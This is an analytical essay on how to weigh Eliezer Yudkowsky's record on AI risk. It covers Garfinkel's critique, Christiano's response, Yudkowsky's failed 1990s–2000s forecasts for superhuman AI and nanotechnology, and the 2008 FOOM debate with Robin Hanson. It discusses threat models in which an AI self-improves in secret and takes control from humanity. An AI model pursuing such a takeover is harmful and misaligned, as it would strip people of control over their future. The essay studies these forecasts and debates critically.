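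Gwern and Garfinkel both cited Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw large donations to AI safety through Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had at first publicly dismissed concerns about AI risk because he assumed experts had good answers to them, but he later found they had barely thought about the issue. In a retrospective, he credited the community around MIRI with being early to an important idea. Garfinkel agreed that this supported Gwern's account of the history, but he did not think it gave people a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's present estimate of the risk to Karnofsky's.

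He explained why with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and most people raised their estimates but stayed much closer to 0% than to 50%. They had moved toward the first forecaster, who may still have been badly overconfident. The five years have since passed without such a war. The 50% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.25, much worse than the 0.0025 for the later forecast of someone who had moved from 1% to 5%. When informed people move toward an early view, this is some evidence that the view erred less than theirs had, but little evidence about whether it was itself too high.

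Another commenter added that agreement among researchers does not resolve a prediction. He also argued that someone with a general bias toward expecting doom might be more likely to find a real danger that others had missed, because they spend more time looking. In that case, Yudkowsky's early alarm about AI would be impressive, but his probability could still be too high. The argument requires showing that Yudkowsky has this bias, and the commenter's only evidence was the nanotechnology forecast.

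Participants also disagreed about how much of the early insight was Yudkowsky's. One quoted a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which he argued that a superintelligent machine should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, an early form of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky influenced Bostrom too. Another participant noticed that a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the speed of takeoff used many terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's 2008 posts.

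Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's influence was irrelevant to how accurate his beliefs were. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate. A commenter objected that by publishing the work Yudkowsky had judged that it mattered, and that he deserves credit for being right. That seems fair, but this is credit for choosing an important subject, and nobody in the dispute denied him that.

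### Christiano's position

Christiano's post of the same day, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", begins with a long list of agreements. He thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity. He expected no clear consensus about the danger before it arrived, and doubted that the world would respond sensibly even if there were one. He also thought many alignment projects did not address the main difficulties. Once AI began to have a large effect on the world, he expected it to make the world unrecognisable within years, possibly months.

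Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about what would happen before then. He objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this requirement with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected to learn a great deal from weaker systems. He also expected AI to become useful for research, including alignment research, well before it could overpower humanity. He doubted Yudkowsky's picture of a single system that suddenly invents nanotechnology and kills everyone, because he expected less capable systems to have changed the world by then.

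He said that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and backed them with fairly clear arguments, but asserted his conclusions much more confidently than the arguments justified. He doubted that Yudkowsky could defend the details of his key claims to an intelligent and impartial audience, or describe his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them.

Both sides could use Christiano's assessment of Yudkowsky's arguments. Ngo pointed to the agreements between the two men, which he expected many other alignment researchers to share, and called them "a significant testament to Yudkowsky's track record". Garfinkel could point to Christiano's charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident, which Christiano based on the arguments themselves and not on anything Yudkowsky wrote in 1999. One commenter worried that readers would put Christiano and Garfinkel in one camp and Yudkowsky in another, although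 Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on many points about how important and urgent the alignment problem was.

The post is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, both for Yudkowsky and against him. The agreements are mostly about events that have not happened, and alignment researchers who share these views may have learned them partly from Yudkowsky. The criticisms come from Christiano, his main opponent on takeoff, who also had an interest in the outcome. But Christiano knew the technical arguments well and granted most of Yudkowsky's large claims, so his complaint about Yudkowsky's confidence is harder to attribute to hostility or ignorance.

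### What Yudkowsky has said

Others defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, so his own position has to come from what he said elsewhere. Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky denies any general tendency toward alarmism. Bensinger accepted that Yudkowsky had also raised an alarm about nanotechnology, but thought that two cases were very few and that both technologies were reasonable to worry about.

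In one of the 2021 chats, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any advance predictions of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered that none especially came to mind, and that on his model of the future he should not expect to know this, apart from rare flashes of predictability. His answer removes one possible source of failed forecasts, but it also leaves his supporters with fewer successes to cite from the years when, on the most favourable account, he was the best person in the world to listen to.

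In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that the field needed people who could write such a document "from scratch without anybody else prompting" them, and that nodding along to his was not enough. His defenders in the discussion explained that if everyone relies on his insights, he becomes the bottleneck, and he does not believe he can solve alignment alone. A critic objected that a man who presents himself as the only responsible adult is in effect telling others to defer to him. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was claiming that other people had not taken responsibility for the whole problem or worked on it rigorously enough, and that deferring to him would not fix either failing.

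## Whether his forecasts from 1996 to 2005 should count

The two clearest misses Garfinkel cites come from texts Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. Both concern the Singularity, a word the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls reading a sentence by Vinge in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

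### His dates for superhuman AI

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" to a mailing list (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, 1996). He advised reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he calculated a date of 2021 from a projection of computer hardware and a simple model of self-improving hardware.

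The idea behind such a model is easy to reconstruct. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, they think faster each time the hardware improves, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On this model, computers become infinitely fast four years after AI takes over the research. The calculation assumes that research is limited only by the speed of thinking, but factories and experiments take time no matter how fast the researchers think. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) quotes and replies to a member of the list who raised a related doubt, that a curve extrapolated upward might level off.

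Over the next few years he gave several more dates.

| When he wrote | Date for superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| March 1999 | 2020 as the most realistic, 2006 as the most optimistic |
| 1999–2000 | 2020 without his plan, with a target of 2005 to 2010 for the plan itself |
| October 2000 | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 |

Garfinkel's second example is the October 2000 forecast, which he dates to 2001. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it from a copy of the Singularity Institute's website archived on 17 October 2000. The forecast concerned the institute's own "final-stage AI". The next sentence, which Garfinkel left out, called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave almost the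 same range to a correspondent who remembered him saying 2008 to 2025 a year earlier.

Some of his earliest dates were goals. He once wrote that he had a target date for the Singularity but did not project when it would occur. He thought that with $100 million a year he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it by 2005. The writer Kevin Kelly later listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction, though it was only the low end of Yudkowsky's range.

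In 1999, Yudkowsky was asked where the 2020 date came from. He answered in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to finish by 2005. He therefore hoped his own involvement would save the field about fifteen years. By October 2000, the institute's published best guess was nearly as early as 2005.

### Why he wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology

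Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), would use molecule-sized machines to build things atom by atom. Some of these machines could build copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours and become more than 68 billion. "Grey goo" is the accident in which self-copying machines consume everything around them. Yudkowsky thought that war with nanotechnological weapons was far more likely and far deadlier than grey goo.

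Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler was giving a ballpark figure of 2013 for nanotechnology and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". As evidence, he pointed out that laboratories could make any DNA sequence they liked and turn it into a protein, and that instruments could place single atoms. He added that a small file from the future, specifying the right protein, could produce nanotechnology overnight. His evidence showed that chemists could make a protein once they had its specification, but the harder problem was working out which protein to make, and no one had done that.

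In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. After recent breakthroughs and investments, he moved the even-odds date to "2010, or earlier". This makes "no later than 2010" look more like his median estimate than a near certainty.

He was more definite about what would follow, expecting nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world unless someone intervened. He thought most people would probably be casualties and that there was a "significant probability" of human extinction, so extinction was less certain in his account than Garfinkel's phrase "by default" suggests. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped explain why nobody had fought a nuclear war, and that nanoweapons lacked these limits. But he had a weak basis for such a confident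 forecast, since he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise and could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology around 2010 and AI around 2020, so his plan required someone to bring AI forward by at least ten years. He thought this was possible because investors could easily fund AI, which would speed it up. The main alternative was uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. In a reply to *transhuman-digest*, he rejected uploading because it needed advanced nanotechnology, which would come after the weapons. He said an AI could instead run on a supercomputer that IBM was planning. In case nanotechnology came first anyway, he proposed survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance to run on nanotechnological computers.

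Others also thought that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that this order would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky's hurry, Bostrom's argument did not depend on a particular date.

### The "greater than 70%" quotation

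Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as giving a greater than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. It cites Garfinkel's post as the source, but the quotation does not appear there.

The numbers probably come from a March 1999 message by Yudkowsky, which den Otter (1999) quotes in his reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. The satirical post turns this into a chance of at least 70% that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. In the archive, the same percentage and years apply to the arrival of the technology.

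Even the satirical version may misread him, because Yudkowsky did not assume that a superintelligence would be safe. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as calling our treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought this route offered about ten times as much hope as all the other happy outcomes together. Let s be the chance that superintelligence arrives before any other disaster. The chance of a happy outcome is then

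0.5s + 0.05s = 0.55s

If that equals 30%, s is about 55%. Of his 70% probability of not "making it", about 43 percentage points would then come from disasters before superintelligence and 27 from superintelligence. If by "making it" he meant only reaching the Singularity, the whole 70% would come from earlier disasters. It is unclear from the message which he meant.

The false quotation does not make his record look much worse than it is. In *The Plan to Singularity* he assigns a 65% probability to 2007–2015 and 95% to 2002–2020, so his probability for 2003–2015 must have been between 65% and 95%.

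### The technical work

The first version of the plan relied on volunteers rather than a small team. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to build an open-source AI architecture called Aicore, much as volunteers had built the operating system Linux. He also planned a new programming language, Flare. The first products would be modest tools that helped programmers find errors. He expected an industry to grow around these tools and pay for better AI, which his side would eventually use to build a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself until it surpassed people. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start.

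He changed his mind after the institute opened in July 2000. According to a note at the top of the plan, a private research team would now design the seed AI, because a better understanding of the problem might have reduced the resources needed. This change made the forecast worse. The earlier plan had allowed for the size of the task, and he gave up that caution because he trusted his new theory.

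Flare's 2001 documentation said the language would solve problems that other languages could not realistically solve. The institute soon shelved the project, and nobody built a seed AI with it.

Yudkowsky set out the theory itself in "Coding a Transhuman AI". *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) already refers to a 200-kilobyte version, and he kept expanding it. In a later edition, he called it the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he says the ideas he already had were enough to complete the project, then jokes that in five years everyone would laugh at this.

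Within five years he had replaced the theory twice. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", written in about 2002, described a mind as a series of layers: code, sensory systems, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. By 2005 he was describing a deeper theory in an essay for people who wanted to join the project. He wrote that it would save time and might let the institute manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant.

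Garfinkel admits he had not properly read these papers, but he knew of no promising later work that built on them. The papers also took a different approach from the one that produced modern AI. In October 2000 the institute rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". Its researchers meant to design a complete mind and then program it. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for replacing theories he found inadequate, but each time he seems to have remained confident that the next one would work.

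### How unusual the dates were

Short timelines were common among the people he read and argued with. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. *Excerpts from The Spike* links Vinge's lecture to a range of 2005 to 2030 for machines that match people, assuming that hardware a hundred or a thousand times better would be enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected affordable computers to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s and robots to match people generally by about 2040. Bostrom wrote in 1997 that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of this century, and later added that he had not thought this more than 50% likely.

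Compared with these, Yudkowsky's calculation of 2021 and his estimate of 2020 for the whole field are unremarkable. His best guess of 2008 or 2010 was about twenty years earlier than Kurzweil's, and it was for an AI that Yudkowsky's own institute would build. Others made similar claims about their own projects, though they did not have good records. A commentator in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007) complained that the AI entrepreneurs Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

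Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology were close to those of Drexler, whom a magazine had quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015. Yudkowsky's pessimism about the consequences was more unusual, even on his own mailing list. Billy Brown, who had quoted the coin-flip remark, thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving without an early AI. Another participant, quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, told members they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists.

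The technology still has not arrived. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no consensus that it was feasible. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, by a researcher with a relevant doctorate, gives a "wild guess" of a 1–2% chance that it will arrive within a couple of decades if transformative AI does not come first.

### What the misses cost

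The scoring rules from the start of the 2022 dispute can be applied to the nanotechnology forecasts because Yudkowsky gave probabilities for them. He did not say how confident he was in his range of 2005 to 2020 for AI, so the table scores it at two assumed confidence levels. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 under the Brier rule and −0.69 under the logarithmic rule.

| Forecast that failed | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
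|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology in 2007–2015 | 65% | 0.42 | −1.05 |
| Nanotechnology in 2003–2015, as misquoted | 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Nanotechnology in 2002–2020 | 95% | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| AI in 2005–2020, read as a 70% range | 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| AI in 2005–2020, read as a 90% range | 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |

The 90% reading fits his account better. He later said his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range at both ends until dates outside it no longer seemed very likely. A 70% range would leave a 30% chance of a date outside it, which is hard to call unlikely.

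The worst miss in the table is the 95% forecast, which Garfinkel's list does not include. Yudkowsky had attached two conditions to it, that progress would continue at its current pace and that no Singularity would come first. The second condition held. Whether the pace would last was a large part of what any forecaster had to judge, so it would be a weak defense to say that the first condition failed. There is a better excuse for the AI forecast, since the institute had said that the forecast depended heavily on funding, and the institute never had anything like a hundred million dollars a year.

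A well-calibrated forecaster still misses one 95% range in twenty and one 90% range in ten, and would miss both once in 200 attempts if the two forecasts were independent. Yudkowsky's were not independent, because both relied on technology in general moving very fast, and an error about that would make both wrong. The chance of a well-calibrated forecaster missing both could therefore be as high as one in twenty. The two misses are good evidence that his ranges were too narrow in about 2000, though weaker evidence than two independent misses would be.

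### His age and the high-school essay

Habryka objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, had called the AI date only a guess, and had since disowned the writing. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay and said a search could find one by almost anyone.

*The Plan to Singularity* makes the comparison with school essays hard to accept. It contains a budget, a list of staff to hire, advice on charity law and a strategy for dealing with journalists. Yudkowsky wrote in it that he intended to spend his life making the plan real, and people seldom organise their careers around the claims in their school essays. It also confirms what Garfinkel had offered only as his understanding, that fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the case for founding the institute. That fear explains Yudkowsky's hurry more than his goal, since he had been urging people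 toward the Singularity since 1996.

His youth at the time is a better defence. Garfinkel replied that twenty is "not actually all that young", and that he expects the thinking of people he knows in their early twenties to predict how they will think later, though he also expects their thinking to improve. Neither Garfinkel nor Habryka had evidence on how well forecasting ability at twenty predicts it at forty. It seems reasonable to give these misses some weight, but much less than if Yudkowsky had made them in 2015.

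Garfinkel's comparison of this belief with Yudkowsky's later one about AI also needs care, because the two differ. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought he knew what to do about the danger and gave humanity up to a 30% chance of surviving. By 2022 he was far more pessimistic and had no plan he believed in. He had once told people to build AI as fast as they could, but had come to see that as the main danger. A tendency towards alarm could explain both beliefs, but so could a willingness to abandon his central project when he decided it was wrong.

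### Disowning the forecasts and learning from them

Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Garfinkel mentions a disavowal that covers everything before 2003. The difference matters for one forecast, the range of 2005 to 2020, because he repeated it in a message in January 2002, when he was 22.

A disavowal shows that an old text no longer gives Yudkowsky's opinion, but it does not remove the forecast from his record, since anyone could then have a perfect record by disowning each failure. But changing one's mind before the result is known deserves credit. Forecasting tournaments often average a person's score over the whole time a question is open. Suppose someone gives an event 90% for the first five years of a twenty-year question and 50% for the other fifteen, and the event does not happen. Their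 average Brier score is (5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.25) / 20, or about 0.39, which is better than the 0.81 of someone who stayed at 90%. Yudkowsky had changed his estimate by the time he explained how he had arrived at the range of 2005 to 2020, which he described as what he would have said "a few years back".

It is less clear whether he understood why the forecasts failed. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes his early mistake as believing in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligent machines, which is an error about alignment. That description also fits poorly with the coin flip of 1999, unless he had been certain that a superintelligence would do what was right and doubted only whether that would be good for people. The message does not mention 2010 or nanotechnology, which supports Garfinkel's impression that the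 later accounts mostly explain why Yudkowsky was slow to see the alignment problem.

The passage that Habryka quoted in Yudkowsky's defence does concern forecasting. But if it means that the young Yudkowsky had not yet learned to use probability distributions, it is not quite true. In 2000, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he gave a distribution for the arrival of nanotechnology and said that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". His curve was much too narrow. The scores penalise that mistake most, and not knowing how to use distributions does not explain it.

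Boys Who Cried AI claims that Yudkowsky has acknowledged that the nanotechnology estimate was badly miscalibrated. That would answer Garfinkel's complaint, but the archive gives no source for the claim and misquotes the estimate.

His conduct is also mixed evidence. In 2005 he still thought a very small team could build a seed AI, and in about 2011 he still hoped to finish the theory, write the program and run it. He became much more reluctant to name dates, which spared him another failed forecast like the one for 2010 but left outsiders without new date ranges to compare with the old ones.

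## The 2008 takeoff debate with Robin Hanson and its later gradings

By 2008 Yudkowsky had grown reluctant to give dates for superhuman AI, but he still made bold claims about how it would arrive. Late that year he debated them with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They argued about FOOM, Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff in one place, in which an AI improves itself and within weeks or hours becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

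The Jane Street audience voted before and after the live debate. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33, because many people became undecided. Hanson called this a win of sorts but thought it probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Garfinkel later listed the 2008 debate as his third example, and others have gone back to the book to judge which man better foresaw the AI of the 2010s and 2020s.

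### What each man expected

Yudkowsky pictured a team of programmers much like the small teams then trying to build AGI. They would find deep new insights, combine them with published work, and go down into a basement to write an AI that could reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. He guessed that researchers still lacked about ten major insights into how minds work. He thought one or two improvements in architecture might then be enough for an AI to surpass everyone else.

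Yudkowsky's argument allowed the takeoff to last a week or two years, as long as it happened in one place. A two-gigahertz processor takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years, and he saw nothing special about the lengths of time that people find short. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

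Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the world economy might then grow much faster, but he doubted that one small project would get far ahead of everyone else. He thought useful technology came mostly from thousands of small improvements by many builders and users. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything in it; a better-designed city in an empty desert would attract few people. He thought a mind likewise needs a vast stock of *content* (knowledge, skills and routines), and he doubted that a clever *architecture*, or overall design, could make up for lacking it.

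Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small team could take over the world by improving its own tools, this one looked well placed to do it. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools need so many small refinements. Yudkowsky thought the feedback would be stronger with AI, because an AI could improve the mind doing the designing, and Engelbart's tools did little to improve their designers' minds.

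Hanson also praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand so that a computer could reason from them. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world. He suggested replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do.

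| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Pages in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the jump happen? | In one project | Across the whole economy | 436, 451–452 |
| What matters most in a mind? | Architecture, and so deep insights | Content and computing power | 406, 498 |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten | Thousands, mostly small | 10, 445 |
| How much computing power does a human-level mind need? | Perhaps one desktop computer | A great deal | 257, 498 |
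| Can different AIs share what they learn? | Not easily | Yes, as designs converge | 278, 339–340 |
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | 226, 228 |

Hanson allowed for one kind of sudden local jump. He thought *brain emulation*, or uploading, was slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. An emulation that is almost right does not work at all. If computing was already cheap when one team got its first emulation to work, that team could make a great many copies at once and gain a large advantage. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies needed for emulation were ready. Yudkowsky thought human intelligence had the same kind of threshold. He compared it to a telephone number, which does not reach the right person if only 90% of the digits are correct.

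How fast a takeoff goes affects how concentrated it is. Both men agreed in 2011 that a faster jump is more likely to stay local if everything else moves at the same speed. A simple model shows why. Suppose the leading project's capability doubles every T months, and its rivals copy each improvement after a delay of L months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves the leader only 1.4 times as capable as its rivals, but if it doubles every week, the same delay leaves the leader about 67 million times as capable. Yudkowsky expected very short doubling times and thought a determined team could keep its secrets, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson expected constant leaks, because employees change jobs and firms choose to locate near each other. He also thought an isolated project would improve more slowly.

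### The exchange about twenty orders of magnitude

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. To show how extreme this is, he calculates that the same pace would mean annual growth of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ percent.

The number came from Hanson, who was estimating what Yudkowsky's scenario implied. He loosely put the number of people in the world at ten orders of magnitude, or 10¹⁰. An AI able to overpower them all would need roughly that many times the capacity of one person, he reasoned, and it would start out far below one person. On page 397 he put the total at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in roughly a week. (Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.)

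Yudkowsky replied that "twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right," unless Hanson meant the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology (p. 400). He expected "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point. After that, it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by some more afterwards.

Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and argues that the prediction would be just as extreme with ten orders of magnitude and a short lag, but he doesn't mention in his main text that Yudkowsky mostly disagreed with the figure. Two to six orders of magnitude is about 7 to 20 doublings, and Yudkowsky did not say in this answer how long they would take.

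Hanson and Yudkowsky also seem to have been measuring different things. Hanson meant the total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. Yudkowsky talked about thinking, and thought an AI could do the mental part of science a thousand times faster just by avoiding the time people waste on red herrings and silly ideas. A thousandfold gain in thinking would raise output by much less than that if laboratories and factories could not keep up.

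### The arguments for a sudden jump

Garfinkel identified four main arguments for FOOM in the debate and thought them far too weak to support such an extreme prediction. One was based on the difference between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky said that the two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much new machinery, and that their brains have almost the same areas. Since only people do science, he concluded that a small change in architecture can make an enormous difference to ability.

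Hanson thought culture explained the difference. Language let people pass on discoveries and add to them, and he thought this ability brings only minor benefits until it is strong enough to sustain itself. The regions that came late to farming and industry gained a great deal because they could copy the leaders, while chimpanzees could not copy what people had. In this respect modern AI companies are more like industrial regions than like species, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips.

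Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90% of it was junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain could not be very complicated compared with an operating system such as Windows Vista. Garfinkel finds it quite plausible that about ten million lines of code could produce a system that can do anything a given person can. He does not think this shows what is holding researchers back, since a short program may still need enormous computing power. The code that trains language models, for example, is short but takes a great deal of computing power to run.

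Natural selection, another of the four, is a simple and very slow procedure. Yudkowsky calculated that if two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection narrows the field by a factor of eight, or three bits of information per generation. It still produced the human brain, which he took as a sign that building a mind does not require a thousand deep mathematical insights. But natural selection had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of organisms, so its success is weak evidence of how much searching and testing a human team would need.

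Yudkowsky had further arguments that minds much better than ours are possible. He pointed out that people fail simple logic puzzles, and that neurons fire about 200 times a second while an ordinary chip runs through two billion cycles. Garfinkel thinks these arguments are mostly right, but he denies that we can infer from them whether progress will be sudden, confined to one project or achievable with little computing power. Hanson made a similar objection in 2008, saying that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to make a car.

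Garfinkel had not read the debate in a few years and warned that his summary might mislead. He added that Yudkowsky had been more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

### 1a3orn's comparison of the two men

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through the whole book and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Using a single document limited cherry-picking. 1a3orn looked for claims on which the fifteen years since the debate had provided strong evidence, and asked whether that evidence would have been more surprising to someone who held Yudkowsky's view or someone who held Hanson's.

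| Claim, in Yudkowsky's direction | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson, clearly |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson, clearly |
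| Human content matters little, given the right architecture | Hard to call, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| A few insights, or a simple design, will go a long way | Depends on how one reads it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought one could defend any verdict from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Readers disputed several of 1a3orn's judgments.

Cyc was the easiest to score, because modern systems do not use its knowledge and greatly outperform it. Hanson had already begun to back away from it in 2011, when he wrote that it might have too little content or the wrong kind. One commenter thought his error went beyond Cyc, because he had believed that people would have to engineer many separate skills and a huge body of knowledge. If so, the success of deep learning, in which a neural network learns from data, should have surprised him badly. This weakens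 the credit he gets for stressing content. Language models do need a huge amount of human writing, but they learn from it during training, whereas Cyc, which Hanson had praised, relied on staff to type in facts by hand.

The question about AIs sharing what they have learned produced the most disagreement. Yudkowsky had written that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts, and so would in effect think in different languages. Hanson had expected designs to become more alike as the industry matured, which would make sharing easier. 1a3orn pointed out that nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly of a single type called the transformer. Engineers can adapt a language model to handle images and combine two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

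A commenter objected that two language models cannot pass knowledge to each other in this way. Another cited experiments in which averaging language models did work, but agreed that the models needed the same starting point and early training. A third would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away. Hanson was right that designs would converge. The evidence that AIs can easily share what they have learned is much weaker, and engineers do most of the sharing that 1a3orn describes.

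1a3orn also argued that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text all at once. That is true, but in the passage 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky was discussing changes an AI makes to its own code. He thought such an AI would find it much easier to keep improving itself than to sell its improvements to an AI with different code. The fact that human researchers can share their methods does not settle whether a self-improving AI would share its own.

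Yudkowsky does worst on computing power in 1a3orn's comparison. He had roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson had written in 2011 that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which is a good description of how deep learning took off in 2012. One commenter replied that if someone had sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers might have worked out what to do with them, but they would probably have got further and faster with modern research papers instead. This is hard to judge, because researchers needed fast chips to find out which ideas in those papers worked.

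For the last claim in the table, 1a3orn cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. A commenter answered that the main difference seemed to be far more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. 1a3orn replied that the dispute could mean several things, and that Hanson looks right if the question is whether many people make the improvements over a long time, while Yudkowsky looks right if it is whether the finished system has an elegant design.

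The overall verdict could easily change because it rests on so few claims. 1a3orn says the question about sharing improvements mirrors the one about sharing knowledge. If the two are counted as one, Hanson has two clear wins, and Yudkowsky has one clear win and one slight one. The seven claims do not include FOOM itself, because it has neither happened nor become impossible.

### Who claims the deep learning years

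Yudkowsky has said that later events fit his side of the debate better than Hanson's. He has cited two systems in particular. The first is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became better than the best human players. Yudkowsky observed that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He thought this looked much more like his picture than Hanson's, in which reliance on accumulated content prevents rapid gains.

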